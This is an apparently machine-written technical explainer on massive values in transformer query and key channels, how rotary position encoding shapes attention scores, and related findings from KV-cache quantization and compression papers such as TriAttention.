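# Massive values in self-attention: why a few query and key channels dominate attention scores, and what this shows about positional information

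## Attention scores and rotary position encoding

Large language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Nearly all of them are transformers, a neural network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The central operation of a transformer is self-attention, which updates the representation of each token with information from other tokens. How much each of the other tokens contributes depends on a score that the model computes from two vectors, a query and a key. In many trained models, a few components of these vectors, known as massive values, are several times larger than the rest. Most proposed explanations rely on rotary position encoding (RoPE), the method these models use to account for word order.

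### Queries, keys and attention weights

A transformer holds one vector for each token of its input. Every layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, so each token's vector accumulates the layers' outputs. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It had 512 components in the smaller model of Vaswani and colleagues and has several thousand in most current language models.

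Within a layer, attention takes place in a number of heads that work side by side. Each head has three matrices of learned weights, W_Q, W_K and W_V. From the residual stream vector x_m of the token at position m (which most current models rescale first), the head computes a query, a key and a value:

q_m = W_Q x_m,  k_m = W_K x_m,  v_m = W_V x_m

Each of the three vectors has d components, called channels, far fewer than the residual stream has. The original transformer had 64 channels per head. Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model used in much of the research on this subject, has 128.

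The head then compares the query at position m with the key at position n. It multiplies the two vectors channel by channel, adds up the d products and divides by √d:

s(m, n) = q_m · k_n / √d

This scaled dot product is the attention logit, or score. The division keeps scores small. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the channels were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the undivided product would have variance d. For 128 channels, that means a typical size of about 11. They suspected that products this large push the next step into a region where the gradients that drive training almost vanish.

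That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores for one query into positive weights that add up to one:

a(m, n) = exp(s(m, n)) / Σ exp(s(m, n′)),  where the sum runs over all positions n′ ≤ m

The limit n′ ≤ m is the causal mask. A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so the software sets every score with n > m to −∞, which makes its exponential zero. The head's output for position m is the weighted average of the value vectors v_n. The layer then concatenates the outputs of all its heads, multiplies the result by another learned matrix and adds the product to the residual stream.

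One property of the softmax matters a great deal for reading large scores. Adding the same constant c to every score changes nothing:

exp(s + c) / Σ exp(s′ + c) = e^c exp(s) / (e^c Σ exp(s′)) = exp(s) / Σ exp(s′)

Attention weights depend only on the differences between a query's scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 102, 101 and 100. A key that scores 1 higher than another gets e, or about 2.7, times as much weight. A channel can therefore add an enormous amount to all of a query's scores without changing the attention weights, as long as it adds the same amount for every key. That amount can differ from one query to the next.

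### Rotating queries and keys

The score does not depend on the positions m and n themselves. If the mask is also removed, shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way, as Li (2026) shows in the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers*. The original transformer addressed this by adding a position-dependent pattern of sines and cosines to the token vectors before the first layer. RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues proposed in *RoFormer* (2021), instead acts on the queries and keys inside each head and adds nothing to the residual stream.

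The method groups the d channels of a head into d/2 pairs, with numbers j = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1, and treats each pair as a point (x, y) in a plane. At position m it turns pair j by the angle mθ_j:

x′ = x cos(mθ_j) − y sin(mθ_j)
y′ = x sin(mθ_j) + y cos(mθ_j)

This is an ordinary 2×2 rotation matrix, one for each pair. The frequencies follow a fixed rule,

θ_j = base^(−2j/d)

where the base is a number that the designer picks, originally 10,000. The rotation itself has no learned parameters. Whatever a model does with it, it has to do through W_Q and W_K, which produce the vectors *before rotation*. Attention uses the vectors *after rotation*. Value vectors normally stay as they are, since position needs to affect the weights and not the content that the weights average.

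Why does the score then depend only on the distance between two tokens? The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Write |q_j| and |k_j| for the lengths of pair j in the query and the key, and arg q_j and arg k_j for their directions before rotation. Turning a vector leaves its length alone. It moves the query's direction to arg q_j + mθ_j and the key's to arg k_j + nθ_j, so the angle between them becomes

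(arg q_j − arg k_j) + (m − n)θ_j

The two positions survive only as their difference. With Δ = m − n and φ_j = arg q_j − arg k_j, the whole score is a sum over pairs:

s(m, n) = (1/√d) Σ_j |q_j| |k_j| cos(θ_jΔ + φ_j)

In this formula, the lengths and the phase φ_j depend on the tokens and the learned weights, Δ depends on the tokens' positions, and θ_j is fixed in advance.

Sign conventions differ between papers. Here Δ is the query position minus the key position, the number of tokens back to the key, which is never negative under the causal mask. *TriAttention* (2026), a paper on compressing the memory that attention needs, uses the same convention. Li writes the rotation in terms of n − m instead, as do Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, but the resulting score is the same. Under the convention here, a pair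 with φ_j = 0 contributes most at distance zero, and a small negative φ_j moves the peak to −φ_j/θ_j tokens back.

The 2021 post *Rotary Embeddings: A Relative Revolution*, by the research group EleutherAI, derives the rotation from the requirement that the product of an encoded query and an encoded key depend only on the two vectors and on m − n. Setting m = n shows that the encoding can leave the vectors' lengths independent of position. Comparing neighbouring positions shows that the angle must grow by the same amount from each position to the next, so the encoding is a steady rotation.

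The RoPE formula does not guarantee that the dependency between tokens decays with distance, although Su and colleagues list this decay among RoPE's properties and the claim has persisted. Each cosine in the formula falls and then rises again as distance grows, and whether their sum declines depends on the lengths and phases. Barbero and colleagues found something like a decay when they computed scores for queries and keys of all ones, but it disappeared with random Gaussian vectors.

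### How fast each pair turns

Pair j completes a full turn in 2π/θ_j tokens, which *YaRN* (2023), a paper on extending the context length of RoPE models, defines as the wavelength. A head with 128 channels and base 10,000 has 64 pairs, and each takes about 15% longer to turn than the one before it. Pair 0 rotates by one radian per token and completes a turn in 6.3 tokens, while pair 63 needs about 54,000.

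| Pair | Radians per token, base 10,000 | Tokens per turn, base 10,000 | Tokens per turn, base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 63 | 167 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 | 4,443 |
| 45 | 0.0015 | 4,080 | about 64,000 |
| 46 | 0.0013 | 4,712 | about 78,000 |
| 63 | 0.00012 | about 54,000 | about 2.6 million |

Pairs near the top of the table are fast and those near the bottom are slow. There is no natural boundary between them, but a useful one is whether a pair completes a full turn within the length of the training sequences. Llama 2 was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Pair 45 just completes a turn within that length and pair 46 does not, so 18 of the 64 pairs (28%) never complete one. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023) report the same split in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, but count channels instead of pairs, with the first 92 completing a full cycle during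 training and the last 36 not.

With φ_j = 0, the cosine of pair 0 drops from 1 to −0.99 when the key moves from the query's own position to three tokens back. Over all 4,096 tokens, pair 63, the slowest, turns by only 27 degrees and its cosine drops from 1 to 0.89. For most purposes, pair 63 behaves as if RoPE had not rotated it.

Raising the base slows the later pairs much more than the earlier ones. Pair 0 does not slow at all, because its exponent is zero and its frequency is 1 whatever the base. Going from 10,000 to 500,000, the value in Llama 3, makes pair 32 about 7 times slower and pair 63 about 47 times slower. Half of the 64 pairs would then fail to complete a turn within 4,096 tokens. Developers have generally raised the base to handle longer texts, and Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 for programming, uses a base of one million. But Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama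 2 with a smaller base also helped it on texts beyond its training length, and that 10,000 was the worst choice they tried. Their explanation is that with a base of about 650 or less, every pair completes a full turn within 4,096 tokens, so longer texts produce no angles that were absent from training.

Some models rotate only part of each head, or none of it. NoPE (no positional encoding) uses the plain product q_m · k_n, so the causal mask is the only source of information about order. Partial RoPE rotates some channels of each head and leaves the others unchanged, so the score is a sum over rotary pairs plus a sum of ordinary products that do not depend on distance.

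Model families rotate different fractions of their channels. Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026) report in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* that GPT-NeoX and Pythia rotate 25%, GLM-4.5 rotates 50%, and the Llama models rotate all of them. They trained models of one and eight billion parameters from scratch and found that rotating about 10% of the channels was enough to bring the training loss close to that of full RoPE, while models without positional encoding (NoPE) ended with a higher loss.

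Two partial models that rotate the same percentage of channels can have different frequencies. The usual rule replaces d in the exponent with the number of rotated channels, which spreads the full range from fast to slow over fewer pairs. Gemma 4, a 2026 model family from Google, uses a variant called "proportional" RoPE in its global attention layers, which cover the whole context. According to the documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, this variant keeps the full head size in the exponent and does not rotate the remaining channels. The unrotated pairs are therefore the ones that would have rotated slowest.

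### Where a pair sits in memory

The formulas leave open which two channels form a pair, and software uses two conventions. One pairs neighbouring channels, 2j and 2j + 1 (counting from zero). The other splits the head into halves and pairs channel j with channel j + d/2. EleutherAI's post has code for both. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the split-half version as a "real" half and an "imaginary" half that share a rotation at each index.

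The choice makes no difference to the score, because reordering the channels of query and key in the same way leaves their dot product unchanged. However, the weights and the rotation code must use the same pairing. Meta's Llama code pairs neighbouring channels, whereas Hugging Face's Transformers library pairs channels across halves. The library's conversion script therefore reorders the rows of W_Q and W_K. Users asked about this step in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk*.

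The layout determines where the slow pairs appear in a plot of channel sizes. The "last 36 channels" of Liu and colleagues form one block, channels 92 to 127, only if the layout pairs adjacent channels. In the split-half layout, the same 18 slow pairs occupy channels 46 to 63 and 110 to 127, so a reader who judges rotation speed by channel number will misplace half of these channels.

A plot in Jonasson (2025), *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, shows the effect in Phi-1, a small Microsoft model for code. Phi-1 has 64 channels per head and rotates the first 32 of them in the split-half layout, which makes 16 pairs. The largest query and key components across its layers form two separate bands, around channels 12 and 28. The two bands are a single phenomenon, because channels 12 and 28 together form pair 12, a slow pair that covers about a third of a turn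 in the model's 2,048-token context. If Phi-1 paired neighbouring channels, the same components would appear as a single band at channels 24 and 25. DeepSeek-V2-Lite stores the two channels of each rotary pair next to each other and puts all its rotary channels at the end of the head, so Jonasson reordered them before comparing the two models.

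## What counts as a massive value and which models have them

The bands in Phi-1 are easy to see in a plot, but comparing models requires a rule for what counts as large. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) call a query or key channel massive if its size over a whole text is more than five times the average for its head.

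### The five-times rule

Suppose a model reads a text of S tokens. Each of the d query channels in a head then holds S numbers, one per token. The rule first condenses the numbers in channel c into their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares:

M_c = √(q_{1,c}² + q_{2,c}² + … + q_{S,c}²)

It then compares this norm with the mean over all channels of the head. Channel c is massive if

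M_c > λ × (M_0 + M_1 + … + M_{d−1}) / d

with λ = 5, a value that Jin and colleagues chose empirically. Keys get the same test.

Suppose a head has 16 channels and the text has four tokens. At every token, fifteen channels hold values of size 1 and the last holds 10, so their norms are √4 = 2 and 20 respectively. The mean norm is (15 × 2 + 20)/16 = 3.125 and the threshold is 15.6, so the last channel counts as massive. If it held 6 instead of 10, its norm would be 12, below the new threshold of 13.1, and it would not count even though its values would be six times the size of those in every other channel.

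This happens because the mean includes the large channel itself. The effect is weaker in a head with 128 channels, where a single large channel qualifies if it is about 5.2 times the size of the others. But several large channels raise the threshold for one another, and at most 25 of the 128 can qualify.

A bigger limitation is that the norm hides how a channel behaves from token to token. These three channels all have a norm of 20:

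| Values at the four tokens | L2 norm | Mean value |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10, −10, 10, −10 | 20 | 0 |
| 20, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 5 |

If these are key channels in a pair that hardly rotates, the first adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which the softmax cancels, while the third changes the score of only one token. To have the same L2 norm as a channel that holds 10 throughout a text of S tokens, a channel with a single spike must reach 10 × √S, which is 80 for 64 tokens and 640 for 4,096.

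Large key channels in real models mostly keep a steady value across tokens. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing*, plotted the keys of one head in layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-chat. A few channels had exceptionally large values that were fairly uniform across tokens, except at a handful of tokens where they were very small. *TriAttention* reports that in most heads of Qwen3-8B, the queries cluster tightly around a non-zero centre before rotation, and so do the keys. A centre far from zero means that some channels hold a large, nearly constant value.

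Massive values also have a part that varies from token to token. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026), a method for storing keys in four bits, first removes each key channel's constant offset, which the softmax would cancel anyway, but token-dependent spikes remain.

### Earlier findings in key-cache research

Engineers knew about large key channels before Jin and colleagues defined them. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache takes up a lot of memory when texts are long. Quantization shrinks it by rounding each number to one of a few levels.

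Outliers make the rounding much worse. Two bits give four levels, typically spaced evenly between the smallest and largest numbers in a group. If a group contains a single 10 and the rest of its numbers are between −1 and 1, the levels are −1, 2.7, 6.3 and 10, and nearly all the small numbers round to −1.

*KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) examined the key and value caches of Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B to decide which numbers to group together for quantization. In the keys, a few fixed channels had very large magnitudes. The values had no obvious outlier pattern. Grouping keys by channel confines a large channel's rounding error to that channel, and in Llama-2-13B it cut the average relative error in attention scores from 47.0 to 9.6. Without quantization, the model scored 66.4 on the question-answering test CoQA. With two-bit storage, it scored 63.5 when keys were grouped by channel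 and values by token, and 52.9 when both were grouped by token.

Another paper from early 2024, *KVQuant*, describes the same contrast in LLaMA-7B but reports that the value vectors also contain outliers, in some channels and at some tokens. These outliers are milder than those in the keys and follow no fixed pattern. This account is more accurate than Jin and colleagues' statement that concentrated massive values are "completely absent" from the value vectors.

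The difference between keys and values also shows up in the weights. *VAR-Q* (2026), a study of models that generate images and video, tested how well the size of the rows of W_K predicts the top 1% of key outliers. Row size alone identified 35–42% of them, compared with 1% by chance. The same test with W_V identified only 5–6%.

Jin and colleagues say in their conference abstract that they show the pattern "for the first time", although their paper cites both KIVI and KVQuant. Zirui Liu, the first author of KIVI, co-wrote the paper with them. The 2025 paper added the finding that large channels align across heads in both queries and keys, a survey of models, and experiments on what the large values do.

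### Where they appear

Jin and colleagues drew heat maps with the heads of a layer along one axis and the channels along the other. In layers 10 and 20 of Llama-2-7B, the large values form stripes because they occur at nearly the same channels in every head. They find this counterintuitive, since each head computes its attention independently, though the heads do share RoPE's frequencies, so a given channel rotates at the same frequency in all of them.

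The stripes also come in pairs, one in each half of the head, which Jin and colleagues see as a sign that RoPE is involved. This pairing fits the split-half layout, as in Phi-1. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that layout for all four models it studies. The formula in Jin and colleagues' paper instead pairs neighbouring channels, which would produce a single stripe.

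The paper is also inconsistent about rotation speed. Its main text places the massive values in slowly rotating, low-frequency pairs, while its appendix describes the bright lines in Llama and Qwen2.5 as lying in "high-frequency regions". An independent study, *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), supports the main text. It measured how much each frequency contributes in Llama-2-7B and found most of the energy in a restricted range of low frequencies. Results were similar for general instructions and school mathematics problems.

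That stability suggests that the model's weights, rather than the text, determine which channels are large. *PatternKV* (2025) tested this for keys by feeding each token's embedding through the model without context, and the outlier channels still appeared. Adding context mainly increased the overall magnitude and left the pattern intact.

Reports differ on how early in the network the large channels appear. Jin and colleagues report them from the first layer in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. *QJL* (2024), another paper on key compression, found no significant outliers in the initial layers of Llama-2 and about four large channels in deeper ones. Both findings come from inspecting plots of example prompts by eye, so the difference may be in how large a channel had to look to count as an outlier.

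Findings also conflict on the effect of rotation. Jin and colleagues saw no significant difference between Llama-3-8B's keys before and after RoPE, but KVQuant found clear outlier channels in LLaMA-7B's keys before RoPE and less consistent magnitudes after it.

Both can be right, because rotation moves size from one channel of a pair to the other. Suppose one pair in a head of 128 channels holds (10, 0) at every token before rotation, and every other channel has size 1. If the pair makes several full turns over the text, both of its channels swing between 10 and −10, with a typical size of about 7. The head then has one massive channel before rotation and two after it. If the pair hardly turns, the head still has only one after rotation.

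Most of the heat maps in Jin and colleagues use a 64-word mathematics problem as the prompt. Across 100 tokens, pair 45 in Llama 3 rotates by about half a degree. KVQuant used a passage of about 2,000 tokens and an older model with a base of 10,000, and the same pair rotates by about 180 degrees across that passage.

### Which models have them

In the survey by Jin and colleagues, every model with RoPE has the stripes and every model without it lacks them:

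| Position encoding | Models | Stripes in queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | Llama 2 and 3, Qwen 2 and 2.5, Gemma 1 and 2, Mistral v0.3, Phi-3, Falcon3, GPT-NeoX, LLaVA, Qwen2-VL | Yes |
| No RoPE | GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Jamba | No |

LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, which process images as well as text, are not fully independent cases, because their language components come from the Llama and Qwen2 families. But Qwen2-VL's separate image encoder, which rotates channels according to a patch's vertical and horizontal position in the image, also has the stripes, in a slightly different form. Jamba is an unusual comparison because only one in eight of its layers uses attention.

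The survey relies on heat maps, mostly of one or two layers per model, and reports whether each model has massive values but not how many. It can't establish whether RoPE causes the difference between the two groups, because the models differ in other ways too.

Small models can show a similar concentration. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports high norms at only a few frequencies across all layers of a RoPE model with 124 million parameters.

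Newer models often normalise their queries and keys. Qwen3, for example, divides each key by its root mean square and then multiplies every channel by a learned gain γ_c:

k′_c = γ_c × k_c / RMS(k)

Massive values can still occur, because the division scales all channels of a key equally and so preserves their proportions. The gain can then make one channel much larger than the others.

*HiFA4* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this in the first layer of Qwen3-8B. Channel 51 leaves the key projection with a size of about 1.08. Its gain is about 34, roughly twelve times the average, and it ends up at about 155. These figures imply a root mean square of about 0.24, so channel 51 was already more than four times the size of the key's typical component before the gain. The large channel appears in the keys of every head but the queries have no comparable channel, so this layer shows only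 the key half of the pattern that Jin and colleagues describe.

The same paper compares five models by dividing the largest key component by the 99th percentile of all key components:

| Model | Largest component ÷ 99th percentile |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 |
| Phi-4B | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.6 |

A model can have massive values and still have a low ratio here. In a head with 128 channels, one steadily large channel makes up 0.8% of the components, and a mirrored pair makes up 1.6%. If most heads have such a pair, the 99th percentile is itself a massive value, so the ratio is small. Mistral 7B has the lowest ratio of the five, but its outlier channels were the most consistent across inputs.

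A different measure can also make the contrast look far larger. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports that the largest key component is more than 250 times the median in some layers of Qwen2.5-7B. None of these checks on newer models uses the five-times rule, so they confirm that large key channels persist but don't show how many would count as massive.

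### Massive activations, outlier features and attention sinks

Three other phenomena have similar names or often come up in the same papers. Two concern the residual stream, and the third concerns the attention weights.

| Phenomenon | Where it occurs | Tokens involved |
|---|---|---|
| Massive value | A query or key channel within a head | Usually most tokens |
| Massive activation | A few residual stream dimensions | Very few, often the first |
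| Outlier feature | A few residual stream dimensions | Many |
| Attention sink | The attention weights | Usually the first |

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single number in the residual stream that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, massive activations occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In one example, four of about 40,000 activations were massive, and the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

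Massive values may be weaker at the tokens that carry massive activations. In layer 3 of Llama-2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the query, key and value vectors of these tokens vary much less from channel to channel than those of other tokens. When a vector varies little, no channel stands far above the rest. The two phenomena are more clearly separate in GPT-2, which has massive activations but, according to Jin and colleagues, no massive value stripes.

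Outlier features are closer to massive values in form, because they are large at many tokens. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) count a residual stream dimension as an outlier feature if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 such outliers per sequence, all in six dimensions. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied a similar criterion to Llama-2-7B and found ten outlier features, none in dimension 1415 or 2533.

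Normalising queries and keys can affect the residual stream and the keys in opposite ways. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that training 290-million-parameter models with this normalisation reduced a measure of residual stream outliers from 28.3 to 6.8. In Qwen3-8B, the normalisation's gain produces the extreme key channel described above. Massive activations can also persist despite the normalisation, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.

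An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) describes sinks in the deeper layers of Llama-2-7B, where attention concentrates on the initial tokens. Sinks and massive activations often involve the same tokens, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either one without removing the other or making the model worse at predicting text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports sinks across autoregressive language models (those that predict one token after another), including small ones. If sinks are that widespread, they cannot depend on massive value stripes, which GPT-2 and OPT lack.

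## How large components enter the attention score

The size of a massive value does not by itself show how it affects attention. Researchers who call a channel or a rotary pair dominant may mean that it is much larger than the others, that it adds more to the scores, or that it determines which token gets the most attention. A pair can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a large pair can add nothing to a score, and a pair that adds the same large amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged.

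### Size, contribution and effect

In the score formula, pair j adds |q_j| |k_j| cos(θ_jΔ + φ_j) / √d. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the lengths of the two vectors limit what the pair can add or subtract:

|contribution of pair j| ≤ |q_j| |k_j| / √d

This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality applied to one pair. Barbero and colleagues cite it to justify using average lengths as a guide to which frequencies Gemma 7B relies on. *TriAttention* similarly identifies each head's "dominant" pairs by multiplying the average query length by the average key length. Both methods rank pairs by the most they could contribute, which may be far from what they do contribute, because two long vectors at right angles add nothing to the score.

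An attention score can be far below the upper bound for the whole vector, |q| |k| / √d. Barbero and colleagues compared scores with this bound for two heads in the first layer of Gemma 7B. In one head, each token attends to itself, and its score with itself reached 70–81% of the bound for the six tokens with complete figures. In the other, each token attends to the one before it. For tokens after the first, the bound in this head ranged from 55 to 102, but a token's score with itself stayed between −1.5 and 5.2. The query and key vectors in this head are also long, but they point in similar directions only when the key is one position back.

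The step from contribution to effect depends on the softmax, which responds only to differences between scores. Take an invented head with three pairs, a query and two keys, A and B:

| Pair | Most it could add | Adds for key A | Adds for key B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Z | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The scores are 32 and 29, so A gets 95% of the weight and B gets 5%. Pair Z accounts for the entire difference in scores, although it is by far the smallest pair. X and Y would look equally dominant in a plot of channel sizes, but only Y would stand out in a plot of contributions.

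### Constants that cancel

Pair Y is not a far-fetched case, since large key channels tend to hold steady values across tokens. Suppose every key contains the same vector b on top of a part that varies:

q · (k_n + b) = q · k_n + q · b

The last term is the same for every n, so the softmax removes it, however large b is.

*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) tested this on RoBERTa-large, a language model without RoPE that adds a learned constant vector, called a bias, to its keys and another to its queries. Replacing all the key biases with random numbers between −5 and 5 left accuracy on a sentiment test at 96.4%. Doing the same to the query biases reduced accuracy to 70.1%, because a constant in the queries does not cancel. Its product with the key changes from one key to the next.

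Quantization methods such as *BitDecoding-FP4* rely on this cancellation. In *SageAttention*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe the outlier channels they found in keys as a large bias shared by all tokens plus a small signal specific to each token. They subtract the average key from every key before rounding to eight bits. In CogVideoX, a video generator, rounding lowered one quality measure from 3.77 to 1.92 without this step, but only to 3.73 with it. The same rounding barely affected a Llama model, with or without the subtraction. Their examples of the shared bias come from image and video models, so they don't show how much of a language model's massive values is constant across tokens.

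RoPE turns a vector that every key shares before rotation by a different angle at each position, so the vector no longer cancels exactly, as it would if every key shared it after rotation. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) derives this for the key bias, which under RoPE contributes a term that depends on position.

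A pair's effect on the attention weights depends on both how fast it rotates and how large its values are, so even a pair that rotates very slowly can encode distance if its values are massive. In Llama 2 7B, the contribution of the slowest pair falls by only about 11% over 4,096 tokens if query and key start out aligned. If the pair's values are the same for every token and add 1 to the score at distance zero, the drop is about 0.11, which hardly changes the weights after softmax. If they add 20, the drop is 2.2, and this pair alone gives the nearest key about nine times as much weight as the farthest.

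### A worked case: the apostrophe head

Barbero and colleagues published enough numbers for one attention head in Gemma 7B to trace a large pair's effect on the attention weights. When a token comes directly after an apostrophe, like the "m" in "I'm", this head attends to the apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the first token, a marker that precedes the text.

They traced the default behaviour to one slow pair. The head has 256 channels and therefore 128 pairs, and the pair in question is number 118, counting from zero. It turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, or roughly a quarter turn over 8,000 tokens, the length of the model's context. Its vectors are nearly the same for all tokens except the first:

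| Token | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (0.7, −1.9) | (−2.5, 1.3) |
| Any other token | (−4.1, 11.3) | (11.2, −3.5) |

For a query from an ordinary token, the products are:

ordinary key: (−4.1 × 11.2) + (11.3 × −3.5) = −85.5
first token's key: (−4.1 × −2.5) + (11.3 × 1.3) = +24.9

Dividing by √256 = 16 gives −5.3 and +1.6, a gap of 6.9, and e^6.9 is about 1,000. If all other pairs contributed the same amount to every token's score, the first token would get about 1,000 times as much weight as any ordinary token. The ordinary tokens' shares add up in a long text, so the first token would get half of the attention with 1,000 ordinary tokens and about 11% with 8,000.

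The first token's key scores highest even though it is small, with a length of 2.8 in this pair against 11.7 for an ordinary key. Ordinary queries and keys point in largely opposite directions, so the large components of an ordinary key lower its score. (This opposition also matters for attention sinks.) The reduction is about the same for every ordinary token, so it does not help rank those tokens against one another.

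Rotation barely changes this. With the vectors above, the score formula gives ordinary keys scores between −8.8 and −5.3 at any distance up to 8,000 tokens and gives the first token scores between 1.3 and 2.1, so the gap is always at least about 6.6.

The head's total scores fit these figures. They are about 2 for the first token and between 0 and −12 for most others, but about 7 for an apostrophe directly before the query. If the apostrophe's key has the same slow component as other ordinary keys, the remaining pairs must add about 12 to overcome it. Barbero and colleagues attribute that part to the fastest pairs, which can detect that the apostrophe is exactly one position back. The pair that determines which token scores highest therefore varies with the text, even though the slow pair's vectors hardly change.

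### Queries and keys as fixed centres

The apostrophe head's nearly constant vectors resemble the clustering that *TriAttention* found in most heads of Qwen3-8B and calls Q/K concentration. The paper measures it with a number from the statistics of directions, the mean resultant length:

R = (length of the average vector) / (average length of the vectors)

R is 1 if all vectors point the same way and 0 if they point evenly in all directions, because they then cancel in the average. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an R of 0.995, while (10, 0) and (−10, 0) have an R of 0, a difference that the L2 norm does not capture.

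In Qwen3-8B, R averaged between 0.977 and 0.980 on mathematics, code and chat. The main text of *TriAttention* puts about 90% of heads above 0.95, but a more detailed count in its appendix gives 84.7% above 0.95 and 90.8% above 0.90. In GLM-4.7-Flash, which computes its keys and values from a compressed vector, 96.6% of 940 heads were above 0.95. The centres also seem to depend more on the model than on the text. When the researchers used them to compress the cache on a mathematics test, accuracy was 46.2% with centres computed from the HTML of Google's home page and 46.7% with centres computed from chat data.

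Tokens can still differ when R is 0.95. If all the variation is at right angles to the centre, this value corresponds to vectors about 18 degrees off centre, with a sideways component a third as long as the centre. That component can be large when the centre is massive. Since the softmax removes much of what the centres contribute, the smaller variable part may do more to determine the weights.

What the centres do contribute is easy to write down. Write q̄ and k̄ for the average query and key before rotation, and put them in place of the actual vectors:

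s(Δ) ≈ (1/√d) Σ_j |q̄_j| |k̄_j| cos(θ_jΔ + φ̄_j)

where φ̄_j is the angle between the two centres in pair j. The lengths and angles are now fixed numbers, so the score depends on distance alone. Each term can also be written as a_j cos(θ_jΔ) + b_j sin(θ_jΔ), which makes the sum a trigonometric series. It resembles a Fourier series, except that RoPE's frequencies shrink by a constant factor from pair to pair and are not whole multiples of one base frequency. The centres determine the shape of the curve. In some heads it peaks at nearby tokens, in others at distant ones.

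*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) reaches the same result by studying a pattern in attention maps. Some heads attend mainly to tokens at certain fixed distances, which appears as diagonal stripes in the map. In these heads, the queries and keys before rotation are each nearly rank-one, meaning that the vectors in each set are close to multiples of a single vector. If their lengths also vary little, each score depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

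### How much of the score the centres explain

*TriAttention* tests the approximation on all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, with a text of about 10,000 tokens. The researchers computed the centres from separate calibration data and drew the predicted curve for each head. They then correlated the curve with each query's actual scores at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and averaged the correlations over all queries. The mean correlation across heads was above 0.5 in Qwen3-8B and in models based on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The first head of the first layer of Qwen3-8B, which they plot as an example, reached 0.72.

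That head's correlation was higher than most. In Qwen3-8B, 53.5% of heads had a correlation above 0.5, 13% above 0.7, and 0.8% above 0.9. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance that a straight-line fit accounts for, which is about half for the example head and a quarter for a head at 0.5. Although most heads are highly concentrated by the R measure, in most of them the distance curve accounts for well under half of the variation in scores.

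The test is also lenient in one respect, because the sampled distances double each time, giving only about 14 keys per query in a text of this length. This spreads the comparison evenly from near to far, as the researchers intended, but hardly tests whether the curve can distinguish the right token from its neighbours. The curve often predicts nearly the same score for keys at distances 1,000 and 1,001, and any large difference between their actual scores must then come from the tokens themselves.

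Correlation also doesn't measure differences in scale. If the predicted scores rise by 1 where the actual scores rise by 10, the correlation can still be perfect, but the softmax turns a difference of 1 into odds of about 3 to 1 and a difference of 10 into odds of about 22,000 to 1. High correlations therefore show that the centres capture the general shape of a head's preference for distance, but not that they reproduce its attention weights.

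### A practical test in cache compression

The purpose of *TriAttention* is to decide which keys a model can delete from its KV cache during long reasoning. The method estimates how much attention each stored key will get later. Future queries don't exist yet, so the query centre stands in for them, but the stored keys are available and the method uses them as they are:

estimate(k, Δ) = Σ_j |q̄_j| |k_j| cos(θ_jΔ + φ_j)

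It averages this estimate over 17 further distances, from 1 to 65,536 tokens. It also adds a term based on the lengths of the key's pairs, and gives this term more weight where the queries are less concentrated.

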